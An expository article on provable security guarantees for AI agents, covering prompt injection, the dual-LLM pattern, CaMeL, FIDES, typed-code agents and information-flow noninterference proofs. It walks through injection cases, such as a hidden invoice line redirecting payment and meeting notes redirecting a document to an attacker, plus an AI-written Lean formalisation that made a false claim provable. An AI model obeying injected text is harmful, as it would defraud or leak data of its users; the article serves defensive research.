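# What Provable Guarantees for AI Agents Cover and What They Leave Out

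## What an agent is and what a proof about one asserts

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop and lets it act by calling tools, which are functions that send email, change a database or move money. The model chooses its actions based on text, much of which comes from strangers. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore built agents with mathematical guarantees. Some of their theorems establish that untrusted text cannot determine the agent's actions. Others establish that secrets cannot flow to outsiders, or that every action obeys a written policy, meaning a machine-checkable rule about what the agent may do. A guarantee here is a proved statement that a modelled system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. People who deploy agents usually want to know whether the agent will do harm. A guarantee answers only part of that question,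 and which part depends on what the theorem covers.

### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. A developer turns it into an agent by giving it descriptions of some tools and wrapping it in a program that reads its output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement. On each turn, the program sends the model the conversation so far. The model returns either an answer in words or a tool call, which is a request that the program run a named function with given arguments. The program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model answers in words.

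For example, an assistant at a small publishing firm might be able to search its user's email, read the firm's files, send messages and pay bills from the firm's account. The user, Ines, asks it to pay the printer's March invoice and tell Tom when it's done. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox, and a program runs the search and appends the printer's email to the conversation. The model then outputs a request to pay €430 to the account in that email, and the program sends the order to the bank. The model next requests a message to Tom, which the program sends, and then writes a closing reply to Ines. Only the program deals with the bank, so its developer can have it inspect each request and refuse some of them, and most guarantees for agents depend on this kind of check.

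### Prompt injection

The printer's email entered the conversation as text, next to Ines's request. Before each turn, the program joins all the messages into a single string, and the model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from text in a document. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in data the agent reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction from the user. Without a password or access to the firm's computers, a fraudster could email the firm an invoice with a line at the bottom, perhaps in white type, telling any AI assistant that the supplier's bank details have changed and that it should pay the balance to a new account at once.

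Developers train models to disregard such text and put filters around the models. Costa and colleagues object that these defences are probabilistic and give no strong assurance, and that users who must approve every step grow tired of reading what they approve. They also note that a model can misread its user or make needless tool calls even when all the data it sees is trustworthy.

### The form of a guarantee

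The guarantees share one logical form: under assumptions $A$, the modelled system $M$ has property $P$.

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; (M \models P)$$

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, tell newcomers to formal proofs that every such theorem means, in short, "assumptions imply the guarantee".

A small theorem about the publishing firm's assistant illustrates this kind of proof. Paul, the office manager, has written a policy with a list $K$ of approved bank accounts and a limit of €500 per payment. In $M$, the system's state is a log of payments, which starts empty. At each step the model supplies some action. If the action is $\mathrm{Pay}(x, n)$ with $x \in K$ and $n \le 500$, the program pays and appends $(x, n)$ to the log. It rejects any other payment request, and all other actions leave the log unchanged. $P$ is the statement that, at every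 moment of every run, every entry $(x, n)$ in the log satisfies $x \in K$ and $n \le 500$.

A run can have any number of steps, so nobody can prove $P$ by checking runs one at a time. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains the usual method, which is to find an invariant. An invariant is a property that holds in every initial state, is preserved by every step, and rules out a violation. Here $P$ is itself an invariant. The empty log satisfies $P$. Each step either leaves the log unchanged or adds an entry that has just passed the check, so if the log satisfied $P$ before the step, it still does afterwards. By induction on the number of steps, $P$ holds throughout every run.

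The argument uses no fact about the language model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) builds this independence into its method by representing the model as a procedure with an empty body. The verifier must allow for every action such a procedure could return, so the result holds whether the model works well, makes mistakes or is under an attacker's control. The paper's theorem for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, resembles Paul's rule: the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list and stops at a step limit. Computer scientists call a rule of this type a safety property, because any violation occurs at an identifiable moment in a single run.

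### What stands behind each letter

$P$ covers only what somebody wrote down. Paul's rule does not limit how often the assistant may pay the same account or require Ines to have requested the payment. Published theorems have similar limits. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so their standard policies constrain tool calls but not the final answer. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception because a rule about typed actions cannot depend on what a sentence means. In David and colleagues' system, the disclosure rules apply to data flows that the tool layer declares, so they do not catch a secret encoded inside a permitted message.

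$M$ is a description of the system and is usually much simpler than the system itself. The model of Paul's payment check has no clock, no network and no second copy of the program running alongside. For their secrecy proof, Costa and colleagues assume that the language model is a deterministic function, and they leave out timing and packet length. Moon and Varshney's state machine omits concurrency, timing and hardware, and their theorem is about that state machine, not the running Python. *PerMIT* (2026), a memory system for agents, has machine-checked proofs, but according to its documentation, only a prose argument supports the claim that its formal model matches the semantics in the paper.

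A formal model can be a very poor match for the system it is meant to describe. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a benchmark team that asked the AI model Claude for a formal model of the database Etcd's version of Raft, an algorithm that keeps copies of data in agreement. Claude returned more or less the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Specifications written by leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but only around 46% on conformance to the real code.

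The main assumption in $A$ for the assistant is that every payment goes through the check. The general form of this assumption, that every effect the agent can have passes through the checked interface, is called complete mediation or effect exclusivity. Other assumptions can contain most of the problem's difficulty. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that an agent never reaches an unsafe state when a solver checks each request against human-written axioms. One of its assumptions is "Structured Intent Fidelity", and the conclusion holds only given "correct semantic abstraction", which means that the formula the solver receives must represent the request faithfully. This is easy to believe for a payment with two arguments, but ensuring it for a long shell script is nearly the whole problem.

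### Proof checkers and the trusted base

People make mistakes in long proofs, so many researchers have a computer check theirs. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks each inference. Isabelle belongs to a family that goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system. *50 years of proof assistants* explains that in this design, the only way to create an object of the type "theorem" is to apply an inference rule to axioms or other theorems. Dafny, which Moon and Varshney used, is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes conditions next to the code, and the verifier tries to prove automatically that the code meets them.

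When a checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and a valid proof can easily be of a statement that doesn't mean what was intended. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to translate a false claim into Lean, that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. (The right answer is 45.) The system declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. Some tools help catch such errors. Dafny (2023), for example, introduced an option that warns the programmer when a proof succeeds without using its goal, which is a sign of contradictory assumptions.

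The checker is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, also produced a bogus refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean and an independent checker both accepted it, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists fixes for three more soundness bugs, which AI adversarial testing had found.

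The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known correctness proofs, think a proof's assumptions are much more likely to cause problems than the proof checking (*What the Proofs Assume*). That still seems right for proofs written in good faith, since the July fault took deliberate effort to exploit. Their view is less reassuring for proofs that an AI system wrote and nobody reviewed, which *The Lean Language Reference* groups with malicious proofs.

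The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. Moon and Varshney's includes the policy, the mapping from modelled events to real effects, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's actions to the verified program. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, has a longer list that includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system and the human operator who approves requests. The main attraction of the approach is that neither list includes the language model. For seL4, the trusted base includes the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and some 1,200 lines that run at start-up.

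A test of a data-compression library with Lean proofs shows what such proofs cover and what they leave out. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that an AI agent found no memory errors in the verified code in about 105 million automated trials. The agent did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program depends on, and a crash in the library's unverified code for reading archive files.

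Kang and Kim point out that many proofs can share the same assurance that the checker is sound, the logic is consistent and the definitions are adequate. But whether the model fits the deployed system has to be checked afresh each time, and an adversary will be checking too.

### Wishes, rules and behaviour

What Ines wants, what Paul's policy allows and what the system does can all differ. Let $D$ be the set of actions the system can perform and $L$ the set the policy allows. A guarantee establishes that $D \subseteq L$, given $A$. It does not refer to what Ines wants. $L$ must be definite enough for a program to evaluate, and her wish on a given morning is expressed as a sentence in English.

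Suppose Paul wanted the assistant to pay only the firm's regular suppliers. Before a machine could check this, he had to decide whether a bindery the firm last used two years ago counts as regular, and what happens when a supplier changes banks. The list $K$ records his decisions, and the proof takes the list as given, whether or not those decisions were good. Engineers need a further argument, called an assurance case, to get from $D \subseteq L$ to a claim about safety in use.

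Moon and Varshney name three ways in which a deployed system can still fail: the proof does not go through, which Dafny reports; a real effect bypasses the modelled interface; or the policy does not match what its authors intended. This list is sensible for the question of whether forbidden actions occur. But Ines can also come to harm when the proof is sound, no effect bypasses the interface, and the policy is exactly what Paul intended.

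### Five places where a harm can fall

The theorem rules out some harms. If the fraudster's invoice deceives the model and the model requests a €400 payment to the new account, the program refuses because the account is not in $K$.

A *mistaken but authorized action* is one that the policy permits but the user did not want. Ines asks the assistant to pay the printer's March invoice, but the assistant pays February's again. The account is on the list, the sum is €430, and no attacker is involved.

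An agent can do damage through a *misleading output*, a false or slanted answer or report that a person then relies on. Ines asks whether any author has complained about late royalties. The assistant overlooks two emails with complaints and answers that nobody has, and she repeats this to her board. The assistant's only action was to search the mailbox, so it did nothing that Paul's policy forbids.

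A *policy error* is a difference between the written policy and what the people who wrote it meant or needed. Paul meant the €500 limit to apply per day but wrote it per payment, so the assistant complies with the policy when it sends an approved supplier nine payments of €480 in one afternoon.

A *failed assumption* leaves the theorem true, but the theorem no longer describes the system in use. For example, a developer might install a plug-in for the firm's accounting software, and the plug-in can submit payments directly to the bank. An injected instruction could then steer the model to the plug-in, and the fraudster would get the money without the payment being checked.

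To classify an actual harm, it helps to start with how it happened. If the effect bypassed the modelled interface or a trusted component broke, an assumption failed. If the effect passed through the interface and the trusted components worked, the policy allowed it, and the remaining question is whether Paul would blame the rule or the assistant after seeing the case. His answer will not always be clear. He could add a rule against paying the same invoice number twice, and someone might reasonably call the absence of that rule a policy error, which would change how the February payment is classified.

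The classification also depends on which theorem has been proved. Suppose an injected email leads the model to pay an approved supplier the firm owes nothing. Under Paul's rule, the payment is mistaken but authorized, even though an attacker caused it. If the theorem were instead that untrusted text cannot choose the agent's actions, the payment would be one of the harms prevented.

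## Proofs that untrusted text cannot choose the actions

Paul's rule limits what the assistant can pay, but a stranger's email can still trigger any payment the rule permits. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted data cannot change which actions an agent takes or their order. Developers usually achieve this by having the model choose the actions before it reads any untrusted data.

### The dual-LLM pattern

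In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. It stores each piece of untrusted text under a name such as `$VAR1` and shows the privileged model only the name.

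Suppose Ines asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`, which the privileged model has the controller display. If the email contains an order to pay a new account, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only produce text, and the controller never passes that text to the privileged model.

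Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. Any other output must stay hidden from the privileged model, because an injected instruction can survive being summarized. Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is hard to build, and a single mistake that leaks text to the privileged model removes the protection. It also assumes that the user's own words are trustworthy. If Ines pastes the printer's email into her request, the fraudster's line reaches the privileged model.

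### How CaMeL works

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a more developed version of the pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw they found in the original. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model has the quarantined model find the address. An instruction hidden in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs unchanged, but sends the document to the attacker.

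CaMeL's privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. At that point, no model has read any untrusted data. For Ines's request to pay the printer's March invoice and tell Tom, the program might look like this:

```python
email = search_mailbox("printer invoice March")
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the account and the amount due in [email]",
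    output_schema=Invoice)
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
send_message("Tom", "The March invoice is paid.")
```

A custom interpreter then runs the program step by step. At the second step, it gives the email to the quarantined model, which must reply in the format the program specifies, here an account and an amount. The interpreter also records the source of each value. Because the email is untrusted, the account and amount are untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks that tool's policy. A policy for `pay` could allow the payment if the account is on Paul's list and otherwise ask Ines to approve it. This check addresses the flaw in the Bob example, but it depends on somebody writing good policies and on users reading what they approve.

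### What the plan fixes

The argument for control-flow integrity is short. Let $q$ be the user's request, $T$ the descriptions of the tools and $u$ all the untrusted data. The privileged model $M$ writes the program

$$p = M(q, T).$$

Since $u$ is not an input, the emails cannot affect which program the model writes. (If the model's output is partly random, the emails cannot affect the probability of any program.) When $p$ has no branches or loops, every run calls the same tools in the same order, unless an error or a policy stops it partway. Ines's program searches, pays and sends a message, in that order. The message's recipient and wording are also fixed, because the model wrote them into the program.

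The untrusted data enters when the program runs and can change the account and the amount. If the fraudster's line makes the quarantined model return a new account, the policy has to block the payment. If the line makes the model return a different approved supplier's account, the payment goes to the wrong firm, and Tom still hears that the March invoice is paid.

How much the plan settles in advance therefore depends on how much detail the user put in the request. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes an agent that has to send today's schedule to a boss whose address it already knows. The agent plans to read the calendar and then email that address. A malicious calendar entry can corrupt the body of the email but cannot change who receives it.

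*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much planning before exposure to untrusted text achieves by itself. It sorts 144 task-attack pairs from the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted injections. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file read that a program for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the calls the task required could also serve the attacker.

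The argument is weaker for programs with branches, which CaMeL allows. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task with its policy checks off, the privileged model wrote a small interpreter, with one branch for each tool, that carried out whatever instructions the file contained. The model wrote the program before seeing the file, as the design requires, but the file's contents still determined the actions. Injections succeeded this way in two runs.

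Retries cause a different problem. If the program fails, the privileged model sees the error message and writes a new program, $M(q, T, e)$, where the error $e$ can depend on $u$. CaMeL censors these messages, but Garby and colleagues point out that censoring them gives no formal guarantee, because the retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks the data. Their own agent, Randori, tests its program on an artificial copy of its environment until the program works, and only then runs it on real data.

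### Tasks that depend on the data

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance at all. Costa and colleagues define the difference precisely. They describe a task $t$ by a request, a set of tools and a set $D$ of possible starting states of the data, such as all the mailboxes a user might have. For each state $d$, $[\![t]\!]\,d$ is the set of action sequences that solve the task. Leaving out calls to the language model, the task is data-independent if

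$$\bigcap_{d \in D} \left([\![t]\!]\,d\right)_{|\neg \mathrm{Query}} \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one sequence of tool calls and a final response works for every possible state of the data. Otherwise, the task is data-dependent.

One of their examples is a request to summarize the top three emails and send the summary to someone as a Slack message. FIDES, the agent they built, can do this with three calls. The first fetches the emails, which FIDES stores under a name without showing their text to the planning model. The second asks a quarantined model to summarize the text stored under that name, and FIDES stores the summary under a second name. The third sends a Slack message, with the second name in place of the message's text. The same three calls work for any mailbox, so the task is data-independent. The definition has to count the name as the argument, since the text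 behind it differs between mailboxes. An ordinary agent would read the emails and write the summary itself before deciding to send it, so an injected instruction could have changed that decision. Costa and colleagues' informal rule is that a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs, which is true of the calls in the three-call plan but not of the ordinary agent's Slack call. The summary can still be wrong, because one of the emails could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty one.

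Now suppose the user asks the agent to check the same three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. The agent should call the calendar only if there is a request, so no single sequence of calls works for every mailbox, and the planning model needs some information from the emails. In FIDES, it can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and read the answer. If the answer is yes, another query extracts the meeting details, which go to the calendar without the planning model reading them.

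Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule because the planning model has now seen untrusted data. Costa and colleagues would relax the rule here, since a bare yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. That is reasonable, but whoever writes the email then decides whether the event is created and what it contains. After $k$ such answers, untrusted text could have led the planning model into any of $2^k$ situations. Longer answers are harder to judge. The design-patterns paper that Willison discusses suggests that a coding agent might safely read method names of up to 30 characters from untrusted documentation. Willison wonders whether a name like `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()` could still do damage (`rm -rf` deletes files).

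Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's general office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The user wants the document to determine the agent's actions, but control-flow integrity forbids this if the document is untrusted, so the agent must either refuse the task or make an exception.

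### Type checking in place of a fixed plan

Two research groups have dropped the fixed plan. Their agents read data, write some code, see the result and write more. A compiler checks the code before it runs and rejects any that breaks the rules.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system in which the agent acts by submitting code written in Scala 3. A capability is a program value that gives access to something, such as a folder or the network. The compiler records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. *LACUNA* (2026), which describes a related Scala system, explains how this confines access. When a program creates a capability for one block of code, the compiler rejects any function that would carry it out of the block. TACIT also bans features such as unchecked type casts, which would let code hide what it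 can access.

Code receives secret data in a wrapper called `Classified` and can process the contents only with pure functions, which hold no capabilities and so cannot write to a file or send a message. If the publishing firm's assistant prints a classified contract, Ines sees the text on her screen, but the model receives only a row of asterisks. A separate, trusted model can summarize the contract, and the summary stays in the wrapper.

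TACIT does not provide control-flow integrity in the strict sense. Odersky and colleagues accept that injected text may influence the agent, and guarantee only that the code the agent then writes cannot exceed the capabilities it was given. If the agent has a capability to pay approved suppliers, a fraudulent email can still cause it to pay one. In this respect, the guarantee is closer to Paul's rule than to CaMeL's fixed plan. The guarantee also does not cover wrong results, leaks through timing, or what an external command does once the agent has started it.

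*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses Haskell, a language whose types record a program's effects as well as the kind of data it returns. In the paper's system, ELBA, a developer calls the agent with a prompt, a list of available functions and the required type of the result. The language model writes a program, and ELBA runs the program only if it has that type. If the required type is a whole number, the program can calculate but cannot access files, so a program that follows an injected order to delete everything fails the check.

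The main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies, in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that adds an entry to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, which the agent can get only by fetching them from DBLP. Haskell's general function for writing files has a different effect type, so the agent cannot use it to get around the rule. In 100 tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of the 1,002 citations from an ordinary agent with web search. The type ensures that an entry is genuine, but the entry may still be irrelevant to the user's topic.

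A program in ELBA can also pass what it has read to a new agent, which is never allowed to do more than the program that called it. Zhou and colleagues show that the dual-LLM pattern is a special case of this. The main agent runs a second agent on the untrusted data and receives a sealed answer that it can pass on without reading. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the second agent may call tools if the labels on the data it has read permit each call, so control-flow integrity depends on those labels being correct.

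### Which systems have machine-checked theorems

The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL rest on design arguments. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and its developers call formalization a "crucial direction" for further work. The argument that $p = M(q, T)$ is convincing for the design, but the interpreter also has to track data correctly. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into fixed text. FIDES has a written proof, but it covers secrecy, not the choice of actions.

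For TACIT, machine-checked proofs cover the basic type system that tracks capabilities. Nobody has yet proved the guarantees claimed for the restricted version of Scala in which agents write their code, as Odersky and colleagues acknowledge.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property a language's types enforce for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. Their proof is written out, but no proof assistant has checked it. It replaces each call to an agent with ordinary code that gets a program from an arbitrary function, checks its type and runs it. Agents can call other agents, so the proof uses induction on how deeply the calls are nested. The arbitrary function stands in for the language model, so the result holds however badly the model behaves. But the theorem only carries over existing guarantees, so if a Haskell library fails to enforce its policy on ordinary code,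 it will fail on an agent's code too.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and produced a machine-checked theorem about a whole agent system. They proved in Lean that every LLMbda program satisfies a form of noninterference, including programs that ask a model for code and run it. This implies that untrusted inputs cannot influence any result labelled as trusted, so injected text cannot trigger a tool that accepts only trusted requests. The theorem is about the same interpreter that calls the language model, which brings the formal model closer to the running system. However, it still treats tools and data sources as functions inside the program, whereas a real bank or mailbox is outside it.

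LLMbda also lets a plan endorse untrusted data, which means explicitly treating it as trusted for a stated use. Randori does this when a user asks it to pay whatever is listed as due in a file. The integrity guarantee no longer covers the endorsed data, so an attacker who can replace the file can redirect the payment.

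## Proofs about where information can flow

A fixed plan stops strangers from choosing the assistant's actions, but it doesn't keep the firm's secrets inside the firm. In the Bob example, the plan ran as written and sent the document to the attacker. Proofs about information flow deal with this problem. Researchers have proved three information-flow properties for agents (explicit secrecy, a form of noninterference, and relative security), which differ in what they count as a leak.

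### Labels and how they combine

The method goes back to Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which arranged security labels in a mathematical structure called a lattice. The labels have an order, written $\sqsubseteq$ and read "may flow to". Data with label $\ell$ may go to a place with label $\ell'$ only if $\ell \sqsubseteq \ell'$. Any two labels have a join, written $\sqcup$, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Whatever a program computes from two pieces of data gets the join of their labels.

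In the simplest lattice, the labels are public and secret, and the join of the two is secret. Costa and colleagues also use a richer lattice, in which a confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When data from two sources is combined, only people who may read both sources may read the result, so the join is the intersection of the two sets.

Let $A$ be Paul, $B$ Ines, $C$ Tom and $D$ Lena, the publishing firm's accountant. Paul, Ines and Tom may read an author's contract. Ines, Tom and Lena may read a distributor's sales report. If the assistant writes a summary of the two documents, its label is

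$$\{A,B,C\} \sqcup \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}.$$

A label with fewer readers is more restrictive, so $S \sqsubseteq R$ holds when every member of $R$ is also in $S$. The assistant may send the summary to Tom, since $\{C\} \subseteq \{B,C\}$. It may not send the summary to Lena, even though she is allowed to read the sales report.

Integrity labels work the same way. With $T$ for trusted and $U$ for untrusted, $T \sqsubseteq U$, so anything computed from untrusted data is untrusted. Suppose the contract comes from the firm's own files and the sales report came in by email. With both kinds of label together, the calculation is

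$$(T,\{A,B,C\}) \sqcup (U,\{B,C,D\}) = (U,\{B,C\}).$$

A join never makes a label less restrictive. An agent that reads one untrusted, confidential email therefore carries that email's label through the rest of the conversation, and its tools become unavailable one after another. *APPA* (2026) identifies this as the reason label-tracking agents get stuck. It replaces the usual response, aborting, with recovery steps governed by a policy.

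### Noninterference compares two runs

Labels are a form of bookkeeping, and a proof needs a statement of what the bookkeeping achieves. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied the classic one, noninterference, in 1982. Let $s$ be the secrets, $u$ the attacker's input, and $O(s,u)$ everything the attacker observes during a run. An agent satisfies noninterference if

$$O(s_1,u) = O(s_2,u) \quad \text{for all } s_1, s_2 \text{ and } u.$$

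Changing the secrets never changes what the attacker sees. For integrity, the roles switch: changing the untrusted inputs never changes the trusted results.

The definition needs two runs because one run can't reveal a violation. Suppose a stranger asks by email whether Ines is free on Thursday, and the assistant answers no. It may have looked at her calendar, or it may answer no to everyone. The way to find out is to run it again with a different calendar. Noninterference is therefore not a safety property like Paul's payment rule, which a single run can break at an identifiable moment. A monitor can still enforce it, but only by stopping some harmless runs as well.

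Most useful agents do not meet the definition. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's availability. Its replies depend on a private calendar, as the user intended. The traditional remedy is declassification, in which a policy names the secrets that the program may release, but somebody has to write that policy for each task.

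*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate language model call to check outputs before data leaves. The model receives the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if it classifies the two as unrelated in meaning. Every outgoing action passes through this check by construction. But nobody has proved that the model classifies correctly, so the trusted base includes the decision about whether an output reveals protected data.

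### FIDES and explicit secrecy

The threat model Costa and colleagues used for FIDES treats the user's messages, the language models, the system instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted and public. The adversary can alter data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, such as an email arriving or a visit to a web page. The adversary can't observe the exchanges between the program and the model.

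FIDES labels a model's answer with the join of the labels on everything the model read, because nobody can say precisely which messages influenced the answer. Each tool call carries one label for the decision to make the call and one for each argument. These labels can differ because FIDES can fill in an argument from a variable whose contents the planning model never saw.

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies:

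- **Consequential actions.** The program makes a consequential call only if the join of the call's label and all its arguments' labels is trusted.
- **Confidentiality.** The program sends an argument through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the argument. With $S$ for the argument's readers and $R$ for the channel's, the condition is $S \sqsubseteq R$.

If the assistant tries to email its summary to Lena, the message violates both policies. If it emails Tom, the message satisfies the confidentiality policy but not the policy on consequential actions, because the summary draws on an untrusted report.

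The confidentiality policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. An injected instruction could still make the assistant write to Tom, though only with material Tom may read. The policy on consequential actions alone lets secrets out, but only when no untrusted data influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues assume that such releases are intentional. That assumption is reasonable when guarding against an attacker, but a model can also release a secret in a fully trusted context because it misread Ines's request.

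Costa and colleagues used looser variants in their tests. Their policy for sending money checked that the decision to pay was trusted, but ignored the labels on the account and the amount. A fraudulent invoice could therefore still redirect Ines's payment unless another rule, such as Paul's list of approved accounts, blocked it. *SPA* (2026) notes that adding rules that go beyond comparing labels makes the guarantee depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

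The formal secrecy property is called explicit secrecy. Let $d$ be the datastore, meaning all the data that tools read and write. Two datastores are low-equivalent, written $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$, if they agree on every public item. As the agent runs from $d_1$, it makes some series of tool calls. Let $g$ be the function that applies the effects of this series to any datastore. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such partial run,

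$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2).$$

The guarantee means that replaying the same calls on different secrets would produce the same public data. A tool that copies a secret file to a public page breaks this guarantee, because a different file would produce a different page.

The printed definition is weaker than its purpose requires. In the formula for $g$, each call keeps the arguments it had in the original run. If the assistant reads a secret file in one call and sends the text in the next, the replay sends the original text no matter what the other datastore contains, so the formula doesn't count this as a leak. FIDES does block this flow, because the text keeps its confidential label and the confidentiality policy checks that label, but the formula doesn't capture this protection.

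Costa and colleagues openly accept another gap. An adversary can learn secrets from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the assistant reads the sales report and then calls a tool that publicly announces a staff meeting, but only if sales fell. The announcement's text is always the same, so replaying the call on another report changes nothing. Yet anyone who knows the assistant does this learns from the announcement that sales fell. FIDES prevents some of these leaks, because text that the model writes after reading a secret inherits the secret's label. But the confidentiality policy applies to arguments, so making a call with no arguments can still reveal something.

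To close the gap, a developer would have to enforce noninterference. Costa and colleagues judge this too restrictive because it would essentially ban any publicly visible tool call after a call that might have read a secret. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, also enforce only explicit secrecy.

The guarantee leaves out timing and assumes that the labels are correct. The FIDES tests, for example, infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. The policies also don't check replies to the user, so those replies can contain injected text. In one benchmark attack, the injection makes the assistant tell the user that a certain place is gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES marks the sentence as untrusted, but the user may still believe it.

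### The branch that did not run

Leaks through the choice of action are hard to track because a program can reveal a secret by not doing something. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL. The program below adapts their example, which builds on one from the 1970s.

```python
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 10000:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(stranger, "yes")
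```

The balance is secret. Suppose the interpreter marks a variable as secret whenever the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret.

If the balance is above 10,000, the program sets `tmp` to false, and the interpreter marks `tmp` as secret. The program then skips the branch that would change `rich`, so `rich` stays true and public. The email goes out because the decision to send it appears to depend only on public data.

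If the balance is lower, the program skips the first branch, so `tmp` stays true and public. The program then sets `rich` to false and sends no email. The interpreter finds no violation in either run, but the stranger can tell whether the balance exceeds 10,000 by whether an email arrives.

In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), Denning and Denning proposed having the compiler check a program before it runs. A compiler examines both branches of a conditional, including the one that a given run will skip. An agent's program doesn't exist until the model writes it, so TACIT and ELBA compile it at that point. Garby and colleagues instead track labels while the program runs, and designed their language, LLMbda, so that the tracking doesn't miss information revealed by a skipped branch.

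In LLMbda, a variable never changes once it has a value. A conditional returns a result, and the interpreter gives that result at least the label of the condition, whichever branch ran. In an LLMbda version of the program above, `rich` would be secret in both runs.

The conversation with the model can change, however. If code that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a conversation labelled public, the interpreter stops the program. In one of the paper's examples, a program adds a message that $x$ is false and then, only if a secret is true, tries to add a message that $x$ is true. The interpreter halts the program when the secret is true and lets it continue when the secret is false, so whether the program finishes still reveals one bit.

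### What the LLMbda theorem states

Garby and colleagues used Lean to prove termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Noninterference" has the same basic meaning as before, that an observer who can see only data up to some label should not be able to tell apart two starting points that differ only in data the observer can't see.

The property is "probabilistic" because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Two runs may differ by chance, so the theorem compares the probabilities of all the outcomes the observer might see. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be these probabilities for the two starting points.

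"Termination-insensitive" means that the theorem allows a secret to affect whether the program finishes, but nothing else. A run that goes on forever, or that the interpreter halts for breaking a policy, has no outcome, so the probabilities in $\mu_0$ or $\mu_1$ may add up to less than one. The theorem requires the two to be compatible, which means that some $\omega$ exists with

$$\mu_0 \le \omega, \qquad \mu_1 \le \omega, \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1,$$

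where $q$ ranges over what the observer can see at the end. Informally, the two could become equal if more of the runs finished.

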